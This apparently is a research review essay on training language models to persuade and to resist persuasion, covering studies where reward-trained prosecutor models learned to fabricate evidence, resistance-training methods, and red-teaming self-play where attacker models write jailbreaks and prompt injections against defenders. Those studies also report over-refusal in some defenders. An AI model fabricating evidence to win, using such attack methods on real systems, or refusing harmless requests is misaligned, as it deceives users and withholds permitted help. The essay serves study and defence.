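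Without an opponent or a check on the truth, training can reward anything that changes the receiver's mind. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Antony Dalmiere and colleagues compared several stages of such training by having 835 Americans read arguments about ten political issues. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been modified to refuse far fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which made it comply. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally used preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

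| What people read | Average change in attitude, on the study's scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, also trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, also given preference training | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments had a clear effect of about 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added almost nothing, perhaps because its pairs came from the same collection of arguments the model had already learned from.

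The receivers were all people, so the study did not test whether the trained models became easier or harder to persuade. Such a result would also have been hard to interpret, because conspiracy training made the model more compliant. That could affect how readily it gives in to arguments as well as how willing it is to write them. A test of persuasion training would need to compare the model's resistance after the conspiracy stage with its resistance after the persuasion stage.

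Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, measured both abilities, but only before training. Four models took turns as persuader and receiver, with the persuader trying to convince the receiver of false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade. Falcon-3-7B was one of the best persuaders but was easy to persuade, while Llama-3.1-8B was a weak persuader but more resistant than Falcon-3-7B. Results from only four models are little evidence of whether persuasiveness and resistance are correlated.

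The researchers then had models use 11 strategies, including flattery, appeals to authority, repetition and fluent wording. No strategy worked best in every case, so they trained the three open-weight models to choose among them. For each of up to 3,000 false claims, they compared messages that had convinced the receiver with messages that had not, then used DPO to make the models more likely to write the convincing kind.

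The gains were mostly small. When the models were not told to use a particular strategy, success rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for Llama and from 68.1% to 69.6% for Falcon, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama improved most when told to use flattery, from 20.8% to 33.5%. Qwen did worse after training in eight of the 12 conditions.

MMLU scores hardly changed, so the training left general capability about the same. A before-and-after test of resistance needs capability to stay stable, but Ju and colleagues did not report how well the trained models resisted other persuaders.

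Ju and colleagues' results might mix the ability to persuade with the ability to resist persuasion. In the strategy tests, each model tried to persuade a copy of itself, and they do not make clear whether the receiver after training was the original model or the trained one. If it was the original, Llama's gains show that it became more persuasive. But if the receiver had also been trained, Llama might have become easier to persuade, and Qwen's losses might mean that it had become more resistant. Testing each trained model against a fixed set of receivers, and then against a fixed set of persuaders, would separate these possibilities.

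### What reinforcement learning does to a persuader

Models can make much larger gains when training rewards them each time they persuade someone. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model to convict, using a list of evidence that the larger model could not see.

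After each turn, the receiver gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's main reward was the change in this probability, with a small bonus for using the right format:

reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score

The stubborn receiver started at a probability of 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, which brought the receiver to about 96%. Qwen3-8B's average increase rose from 37 points to 86.

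The models achieved this partly by inventing evidence. They made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. They also more often distorted real evidence and told the receiver what to believe. The fabrication carried over to new settings, where they sold houses or gave nutrition advice. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief. But the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could favour whichever successful methods the models found most easily.

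Wei and colleagues also tested the prosecutors' own judgement, so their study is the most relevant of these to whether learning to persuade affects resistance to arguments. They collected fabricated claims and asked each model, at different points in its training, whether the claims were true. In one case, a man had shot someone dressed in white during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, and the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The model could check this claim against the list of evidence.

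As training went on, both models judged more of the same fabricated claims to be true. They also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately. Learning to persuade therefore seems to have made them worse at spotting the kind of false claims they were learning to make, even though the fabrications from later in training were easier to spot.

The test used only fabricated claims. A model that had become more inclined to call any statement true would make the same mistakes, even if it could still tell true claims from false ones as well as before. The researchers would need to include real evidence in the test to distinguish a change in the criterion from a fall in d′. It is also unclear whether learning to persuade caused the effect, or whether 100 steps of training on another task would have done something similar to such small models.

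Training in the opposite direction had much less effect. Wei and colleagues gave the models extra training in telling real evidence from fabricated evidence while they learned to persuade. Some examples changed one detail of real evidence and others reworded it, so the models could not rely on length or style. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used nearly as many dishonest or coercive strategies as models without the extra training.

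Punishing dishonest strategies worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each banned strategy that another model detected, the same reduction as for a 30-percentage-point drop in the receiver's belief. In models that had not been changed in any other way beforehand, this penalty cut the use of banned strategies by more than half, but their persuasiveness also improved much less. The penalty did not make them significantly better at spotting fabrications.

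Of the two abilities, practice at judging claims improved only the models' judgement, and penalties improved only how honestly they argued. This makes it less likely that a single ability underlies both, but it is weaker evidence about whether better judgement makes a model more or less persuasive.

Checking a claim against a list is also easier than resisting someone who argues for it. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained prosecutors would change their answers after hearing a misleading argument from another model. A model that becomes worse at spotting fabrications would probably be easier to mislead with invented evidence, but it might still resist arguments that misuse true facts, like the one about the elves.

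## Training models to resist misleading arguments and accept sound ones

Researchers have also trained models to resist misleading arguments. If arguing and resisting depend on the same skill, this training might also make a model argue better, or it might work only on models that already argue well.

The main difficulty has been that a model trained only to resist arguments may also reject corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), which is meant to avoid this by using examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion.

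### How Persuasion-Balanced Training works

Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss a trivia question. Each first answers without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the model that answers second tends to copy. They then take turns as persuader and receiver. The persuader writes three alternative replies, which use logic, appeal to emotion or claim expertise. The receiver writes two, one when told to agree where possible and one when told never to change its answer. Each reply starts a new branch of a conversation tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

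Every reply then gets a score:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly below it

In one example, the correct answer is Shirley Bassey and the persuader argues for Paul McCartney. If the receiver insists on Bassey and two later replies on that branch are also correct, its reply scores 3. If it accepts McCartney, the branch ends and its reply scores 0. The two replies form a preference pair that trains the receiver to resist persuasion. If the receiver had started with McCartney and the persuader had argued for Bassey, the reply that changed its answer would score higher, and the pair would train it to accept persuasion.

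The scores depend on which answers are correct, so training can reward a reply that reaches the truth through poor reasoning.

The trees produced more resistance pairs than acceptance pairs, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some resistance pairs to even out the numbers. They fine-tuned models on the better replies, then trained them on the pairs with DPO. They also used the same conversations to train Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than the models that wrote them.

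### What one-sided training does

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on only the resistance pairs or only the acceptance pairs. They then put each model into the middle of new trivia conversations. In half, the model's side had the correct answer and the partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the partner was right. Each cell of the table shows how often the model kept a correct answer, then how often it accepted a correction.

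| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Acceptance only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
| Resistance only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Resistance-only training made Mistral-7B much better at keeping correct answers, but it then rejected most corrections. If we count every lost answer as yielding, its criterion (reluctance to change an answer) rose from −0.53 to 0.57, while its d′ (ability to tell when to change one) fell from −0.26 to −0.38. Balanced training raised its d′ to 0.31 and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 0.41 to 1.34.

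Acceptance-only training made Llama-3.1-70B accept slightly more corrections and many more wrong answers. The two smaller models accepted no more corrections than before.

The one-sided pairs probably cause this damage because a simple rule fits all of them. If every preferred reply keeps the original answer, a model can learn never to change its answer, without learning to judge which answer is right. Mixing the two kinds of pair makes that rule fail about half the time.

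Resistance-only training made Llama-3.1-70B slightly worse at keeping correct answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this. When the untrained model was asked whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. After resistance-only training, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 44%. The balanced model scored 73% both before and after being asked.

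Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the balanced Llama-3.1-8B switch answers. They could predict its decision about 96% of the time from just the probabilities it gave to its own answer and its partner's. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to have learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible. An argument might still work by making an answer seem more plausible, but the researchers did not measure argument quality. If the model relies mostly on what it already knows, it may have little protection against misleading arguments on subjects it knows poorly.

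### Better partners in a discussion

A model that gives way too easily can also make a team less accurate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. Both models answered alone, then discussed the question. The model that spoke first in the discussion was the first to see the other's answer and reconsider its own. When the untrained 70B model went first, it often adopted the weaker model's mistakes, and the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when the 8B model went first.

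With balanced training, the 70B model scored only 2.1 points lower than it did alone, even when it went first. The team's average accuracy across both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%. The model trained only to resist was a poor partner because it always disagreed and sometimes would not answer.

### Harder questions and safety

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a larger test called DuET-PD. It uses 1,300 academic questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety test in which one option is safe and the others are harmful. After answering a question, the model receives three misleading messages if it was right or three corrections if it was wrong. Each message states an answer and usually adds an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion.

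GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly at first, but only 27.32% after three misleading messages, so it gave up about half of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 37.38% to 1.25%. On the safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only about 12% of its safe answers, but it also rejected most corrections, accepting just 26%, compared with 85% on MMLU-Pro.

Repeating a wrong answer, without giving an argument for it, made seven open models abandon correct answers 76% of the time on average, at least as often as any more elaborate appeal did. A defence for these models has to stop them from giving in to unsupported claims before skill at finding flaws in arguments can help much.

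To improve Llama-3.1-8B, Tan and colleagues trained it with a method they call Holistic DPO, which uses three types of training example. One of their psychology questions can illustrate all three. The question is what kind of variables a functional analysis, a method for finding what causes a behaviour, is meant to identify. The correct answer is "controlling" and the tempting wrong answer is "dependent".

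A *baseline* example contains only the question, and marks "controlling" as better than a wrong answer.

In a *resist* example, the model has correctly answered "controlling", and the user replies that the answer is "dependent" and cites a journal. One preference pair favours a polite refutation over the model's original reply. The refutation might explain that the dependent variable is the behaviour itself, whereas the analysis looks for what controls it. Another pair repeats the question after the refutation and favours "controlling".

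In a *relent* example, the model has wrongly answered "dependent", and the user argues that the answer is "controlling" because knowing what controls a behaviour helps people change it. In one pair, the preferred reply thanks the user and explains why the correction is right, and in another, the preferred reply answers "controlling" when the question comes up again.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the refutations and the replies accepting corrections. The full training set had about 48,000 pairs, split almost evenly between resisting and relenting. The table shows how the trained models responded after three messages, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

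| Questions | Training | Yields to misleading | Yields to sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.41 | −2.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | Holistic | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| Safety | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| Safety | Holistic | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.62 | 0.27 |

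On MMLU-Pro, resist-only training turned a model that accepted nearly everything into one that rejected nearly everything, and d′ hardly moved.

Holistic DPO worked far better on safety than on MMLU-Pro. On safety, accuracy after misleading messages rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the share of corrections accepted fell by only 1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy after misleading messages rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%, and the share of corrections accepted fell by 9.3 points.

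Safe answers may be easier to recognise. One question asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the safe option suggests talking to a financial adviser. A model can learn to prefer such options without weighing the arguments for the others. In line with this, Holistic DPO raised accuracy on the safety questions from 72% to 89% before any persuasion. That left only about 50 test questions on which the trained model needed correcting, and they may have been unusually hard.

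Over-correction also depends on the amount of training. Trained on a fifth of the resist-only data, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to 13.6% of misleading messages on safety questions and accepted 64.8% of corrections, close to the full Holistic DPO result. Trained on two fifths, it accepted only 10.4% of corrections. A developer who measured only resistance would see the scores keep improving and have no reason to stop training.

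### Balanced examples do not always help

In 2026, Ma and colleagues found that training models on examples of both resisting unsupported pushback and accepting good evidence often fails to improve both behaviours. They used DPO to train four small open models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. Adding examples of models rightly changing their answers helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two behaviours still did not both improve. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded before training, and training it to resist made it yield more on all four datasets.

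Ma and colleagues think the two behaviours are hard to separate because they use many of the same parts of the network. They ranked neurons by their influence on each behaviour, and on one dataset the two top-50 lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. However, they identified these neurons by comparing conversations with and without a follow-up message, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any follow-up message, whether or not it contains evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with true and false claims and found directions that they could adjust separately.

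*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tries to reduce both yielding and stubbornness by steering how much attention a model gives each part of a text. In its most demanding test, a user insists on one answer while a supplied passage supports another, and neither matches the model's original answer. The model's reply shows whether it was stubborn, gave in to the user or followed the passage. But the passages are false by design, so a model scores well by dropping a true answer for a false one from the passage. Success on this test would not show that a model can spot misleading evidence.

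### Training models on their own failures

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler method. For each of six models, they collected 500 cases in which persuasion had made the model drop a correct answer. They used 400 for fine-tuning and kept 100 for testing.

In one training example, the question is whether cradle cap, a scaly rash on a baby's scalp, can make hair fall out. The correct answer is yes. The persuasive message is an appeal to imagine the relief of knowing that the baby's hair is safe. The model was trained to answer yes, dismiss the message as rhetoric and repeat its answer, without discussing cradle cap or what is wrong with the message. The other examples use the same template, with only the question, answer and name of the tactic changed.

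The table shows how often each model kept its correct answers with no defence, with a prompt telling it to hold on to them, and after fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
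| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The fine-tuning method may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead. Huang and colleagues trained it through OpenAI's service and trained the others, including Mistral and the Llama models, with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Because Mistral and the Llama models were trained the same way, the method cannot explain why Mistral improved so much more than they did.

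Llama 3.3-70B could also resist more than it did after fine-tuning, since the prompt alone raised its score to 39.2%. Llama models can learn resistance, as both PBT and Holistic DPO worked on versions of Llama 3.1. Those methods used many more examples, in conversations like those in their tests. Huang and colleagues' training examples put the question and the argument in a single message and asked for an explanation, whereas their test spread the persuasion over several turns and recorded a one-word answer. The Llama models may have learned to write the explanation without changing how they chose their one-word answers.

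Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier preference training may matter too, or that 400 examples are enough to change some architectures but not others. They did not test these explanations separately. The averages also combine very different results across topics. After fine-tuning, Mistral kept 98% of its correct answers on hate speech but only 64% on general factual questions.

The models lost little knowledge in training, since all six still answered at least 91% of the test questions correctly before any persuasion. However, Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models still accepted corrections. In every training example, the response rejects the argument, so GPT-4o-mini could have reached 98.6% by ignoring arguments altogether. It already ignored most correct suggestions in the tests by Nee and colleagues.

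### Whether resistance training changes how well a model argues

Training on Huang and colleagues' examples raised Mistral's resistance by 44 points, though the examples gave it no practice at persuading anyone or explaining what was wrong with an argument. A prompt alone raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance by 35 points. Resistance can therefore change greatly without training in persuasion. Arguing skill might still help a model resist, but differences in training and prompting could easily hide its effect when researchers compare models.

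The results for PBT and Holistic DPO are harder to interpret because both methods include some practice at arguing. In PBT, a reply scores higher if it leads the partner to the correct answer, so the training partly rewards persuading others of the truth. Holistic DPO trains the model to write refutations. In either case, better arguing could explain some of the improvement.

None of the four teams that trained models this way reported how persuasive the models were afterwards. The closest evidence comes from PBT's team discussions. On a set of commonsense questions, the untrained 8B partner finished with 78.3% accuracy when the balanced 70B model spoke first and 72.2% when an untrained 70B model did. When the 8B model spoke first, it did about equally well with either 70B model. The balanced model may have argued better, or it may simply have kept its correct answers long enough for the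 partner to adopt them.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues read 20 of the trivia discussions, and their findings fit persistence better than skill at arguing. The balanced model repeated itself in 11 of them and often said how confident it was. When its partner named the wrong landlord for the pub in the British sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, the model gave the right name, said the partner's was wrong and said it was 100% confident, but offered no evidence.

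A direct test of persuasiveness before and after resistance training would need to score true and false claims separately. Most models argue better for claims they agree with, so a model that holds its correct answers more firmly might become more persuasive when arguing for true claims and less persuasive when arguing for false ones. An average over both could then show no change.

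## Training attackers and defenders together

Safety researchers already train models to mislead and to resist being misled in the same experiment, but using attacks rather than arguments. These experiments are a form of *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model do something it should refuse or ignore. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts that work.

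Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker when the defender fails and the defender when it does not. A defender could avoid every failure by refusing every request, so researchers usually also include harmless requests and reward the defender for helping with them.

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be better at both attacking and defending, so the useful test is to make one model better at attacking and check whether it also gets better at defending.

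### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of weights to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model different instructions for each role. The attacker receives a plain harmful or harmless request and rewrites it so that the defender is likely to treat it wrongly. The defender sees only the rewritten request. Both can reason privately before they write. Another model, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

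The defender gains reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, which makes the game *zero-sum*. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Leaving out such bonuses, the objective is:

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's response, r is a score from −1 to 1, and E is the average over many games. The defender D is trained to raise this average, and the attacker A is trained to lower it.

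Liu and colleagues prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt if the game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still produced an unsafe response, which scores −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, because the theorem assumes that a refusal scores 0, so the game could not have been at an equilibrium.

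The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" only means that the scoring model detects no harm. A safe equilibrium can also be useless, since *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing every request is an optimal defence in a game that rewards only safety. Self-RedTeam guards against this by also rewarding answers to harmless requests.

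The theorem also gives no reason to share weights. Its proof lets each player change its strategy independently, which is easier for two separate models than for one network playing both roles. Liu and colleagues shared the weights to save memory and to let the model find and correct its own blind spots.

### Better attacks or a shared skill

To see what self-play added, Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak contain harmful prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and WildJailbreak also has harmless prompts that look harmful. The d′ and c values are calculated from the WildJailbreak results. A harmful response counts as yielding to a misleading message, and an answer to a harmless prompt counts as yielding to a sound one.

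| Training | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 1.76 | −1.53 |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 2.08 | −1.08 |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 2.30 | −0.54 |

Self-play made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than defender-only training did, but it also made the model more reluctant to answer in general. Over-refusal was much worse when self-play didn't include private reasoning. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B trained this way succeeded only 0.4% of the time in WildGuardTest, but the model answered just 52.8% of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 98.4%. With private reasoning, it answered 85.2%.

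Self-play may have helped by providing better training data (the *data route*). The attacker kept writing new prompts aimed at the defender's current weaknesses, and any defender trained on those prompts might have improved as much, whoever wrote them. Practice at attacking might also have changed weights that the model uses to defend, so that it recognises attacks better, for example (the *shared-skill route*). Only the shared-skill route bears on whether skill at misleading others makes a model harder to mislead.

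Self-play gave the model both fresh attacks and practice at writing them, so either could have caused the drop from 9.4% to 5.4%. Self-play also used about 50% more training examples and took 44% to 48% longer. Its relative advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful responses to keep the models good at conversation. Attack success on WildGuardTest was then 12.2% with defender-only training and 8.0% with self-play. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods performed about equally on the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, another safety test.

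Liu and colleagues also trained models only to attack, against a defender that never changed. If these models had become better at defending without practicing it, that would have been good evidence for the shared-skill route. But the researchers scored them only as attackers, even in the appendix.

The attacker-only results suggest why self-play produced useful training data. When GPT-4o sorted a sample of about 250 attacks by tactic, 86.3% of the attacks from attacker-only training used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Because the defender changes during self-play, the attacker has to keep looking for new tactics, so the defender trains on a wider range of attacks.

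### Gains without shared weights

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against using one model as both attacker and defender. They think sharing weights entangles the two objectives and can lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will be unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues accept part of this concern, since they recommend extra safeguards in case users activate the attacker role. But a model that can produce harmful text on request is not necessarily easier to mislead.

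Their own method, AdvGame, trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The game is not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. A judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one separately, and both models learn from its preferences. To keep training stable, a moving average of each model's recent weights generates the training examples.

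The table compares attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, including versions of AdvGame with one part changed. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge from Liu and colleagues, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame with an attacker that does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% |
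| AdvGame with responses scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame without the moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

AdvGame's defender was much harder to attack than Self-RedTeam's, but it answered slightly fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (94.4% compared with 98.4%). Together, these results give a d′ of about 3.0 for AdvGame and 2.4 for Self-RedTeam, so AdvGame's defender was not harder to attack just because it refused more often.

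Separate weights are unlikely to explain most of the advantage. Without the moving average, AdvGame still had separate weights but was more vulnerable than Self-RedTeam on both tests. Paulus and colleagues also built a version that learned from scores by reinforcement learning, as Self-RedTeam does. Attacks on this version succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, and 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak, clearly less often than against Self-RedTeam. The amount of training also differed, with AdvGame taking up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors and Self-RedTeam's experiments about two to four hours on four of the same type.

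The version of AdvGame whose attacker learns to write prompts in the right format, but not to attack better, is better evidence about the two routes. AdvGame's models share no weights, so an attacker's skill can reach the defender only through the prompts it writes. When the attacker was allowed to improve, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 16.6% to 8.5%, which shows that the data route can produce large gains by itself.

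New attacks seem to help the defender more when the attacker keeps learning. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) compared two attackers that wrote new tasks throughout the defender's training. Only one kept learning, and the defender trained against it did better on every reported measure of safety and general ability. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker's initial skill also mattered. The defender was much more vulnerable on two safety tests when the attacker began as an ordinary model instead of one already trained on simpler attacks, but its willingness to answer harmless requests barely changed.

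### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has used the data route on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker of the same name, starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-Red mostly learned to write prompt injections. It earned reward when an attack worked and stayed within what a real attacker could change. The defenders were separate models, which earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

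In early experiments with only one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed them to look for each one's weaknesses. The final run used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller, more controlled experiment. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defenders that trained alongside their attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to new attacks. The attacker and defender were different models here too, so the defenders must have benefited through the attacks they faced.

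OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. For one set of tests, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across that stronger half and other tasks held out of training. When GPT-Red attacked it in a setting based on a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, after a human check corrected one grading mistake.

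The largest published gain was on a difficult category of direct attacks, where robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. These models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's attacks may not account for the whole gain. OpenAI has also used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, which makes it harder to tell how much the final version added.

The main evaluations test GPT-Red only as an attacker, so they do not show whether learning to attack changed its own resistance. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompt injections to GPT-Red and a copy of GPT-5.5, the model it started as, and comparing how often each one followed them. For a fair comparison, the copy would need to have trained on the same ordinary tasks that GPT-Red was given to preserve its other abilities, but without practising attacks.

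### Evidence that sharing weights matters

The closest published test of the shared-skill route comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. Their method, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model as attacker and defender. A judge scores each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the score sets both rewards:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

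The two rewards always add up to 1. The model also practises on its earlier failures, both harmful goals it could not write a working attack for and attacks it failed to resist. It revisits those with low rewards and those it has practised least, and drops each one once it has learned to handle it.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models against each other. They tested four base models against six attack methods, and attacks succeeded more often with separate models than with a shared one in all 24 combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate was 6.2% with separate models and 2.0% with a shared one. The difference was smaller for Mistral3-8B, which averaged 8.0% with separate models and 5.3% with a shared one.

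The shared-skill route predicts this result, but other explanations are possible. A separate attacker would develop different attacks from a model that plays both roles, so the defenders probably trained on different data. Wang and colleagues do not report matching the attacks or the total amount of training.

The shared model may also have become more reluctant to help. All 5,000 requests in its training data were harmful, and the reward depended only on safety, so the defender could have maximized it by refusing everything. On a test of over-refusal, the trained shared version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.3% of safe requests, less than the other defences in the comparison. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the version with separate models, so the published results don't show whether sharing weights improved the defender's d′ or only raised its criterion.

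Safety Self-Play shows that one network, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, can become good at both attacking and defending. Its attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 59.0% of the time, about as often as those of a model trained specifically to attack (57.5%).

Self-RedTeam provides more direct evidence that behavior can transfer between the roles, but what transfers looks more like a habit of refusing than a skill. Llama-3.1-8B already tended to refuse too much, and when playing the attacker it refused to write the required attacks about 25% of the time. A version with its safety training largely removed refused about 7% of the time, and the Qwen models almost never did. Liu and colleagues think that safety training can carry over into the attacker role through the shared weights. They also compared two training runs of a Llama model. The run whose attacker had started refusing produced a defender that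 was safer on harmful prompts and less willing to answer harmless ones, but both differences were small enough to be normal variation between runs.

La Malfa and colleagues had the attacker and defender share some weights but not others. They froze a model and trained two *adapters*, small sets of added weights, one for attacking and one for defending. Training one adapter could not change the other, but the model still improved in both roles, including on kinds of harm that were not in its training. A model can therefore improve at both attacking and defending without sharing what it learns between the two roles.

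### A matched comparison

To test whether skill at attacking carries over to defence, researchers would need to compare defenders that see the same attacks and differ only in whether they also practise attacking. This is hard in ordinary self-play because any change to the defender also changes the attacks that follow.

One solution would be to train an outside attacker against a spare copy of the model and save every attack it writes. The researchers would then train three more copies as defenders on those attacks, in the same order and with the same rewards. The attacks would still become harder over time, but they would not depend on how well any of the three defenders was doing.

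| Copy | Defence training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| A | The saved attacks | None |
| B | The saved attacks | Attacking a separate target |
| C | The saved attacks | Rewriting harmless text, with as much compute as B |

Copy B uses the same weights to attack and defend, but is never trained to defend against its own attacks. The important comparison is between B and C, because they do the same amount of training. Comparing A with C would show whether extra training of any sort makes a difference.

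Suppose attacks succeed against the original model 30% of the time, and training reduces this to 12% for A, 11% for C and 6% for B. The saved attacks would account for 18 points of B's 24-point drop, extra training for one, and practice at attacking for five. If B and C both ended at 11%, there would be no sign of a shared skill. If B ended at 16%, learning to attack would have made the model easier to attack.

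The test would have to use new attacks and include harmless requests that look harmful. Without those requests, B might appear better only because it had become more reluctant to help. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times. For one Llama model, eight Self-RedTeam checkpoints had an average attack success rate of 24.0% ± 8.1 points on WildJailbreak, so a five-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

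A fourth copy could train only as an attacker and then take the same tests. If it resisted attacks better than the original model, that would be strong evidence that attacking and defending share a skill. If it did no better, practising attacks might still help a model that is learning to defend at the same time.

### Refusing a request and resisting an argument

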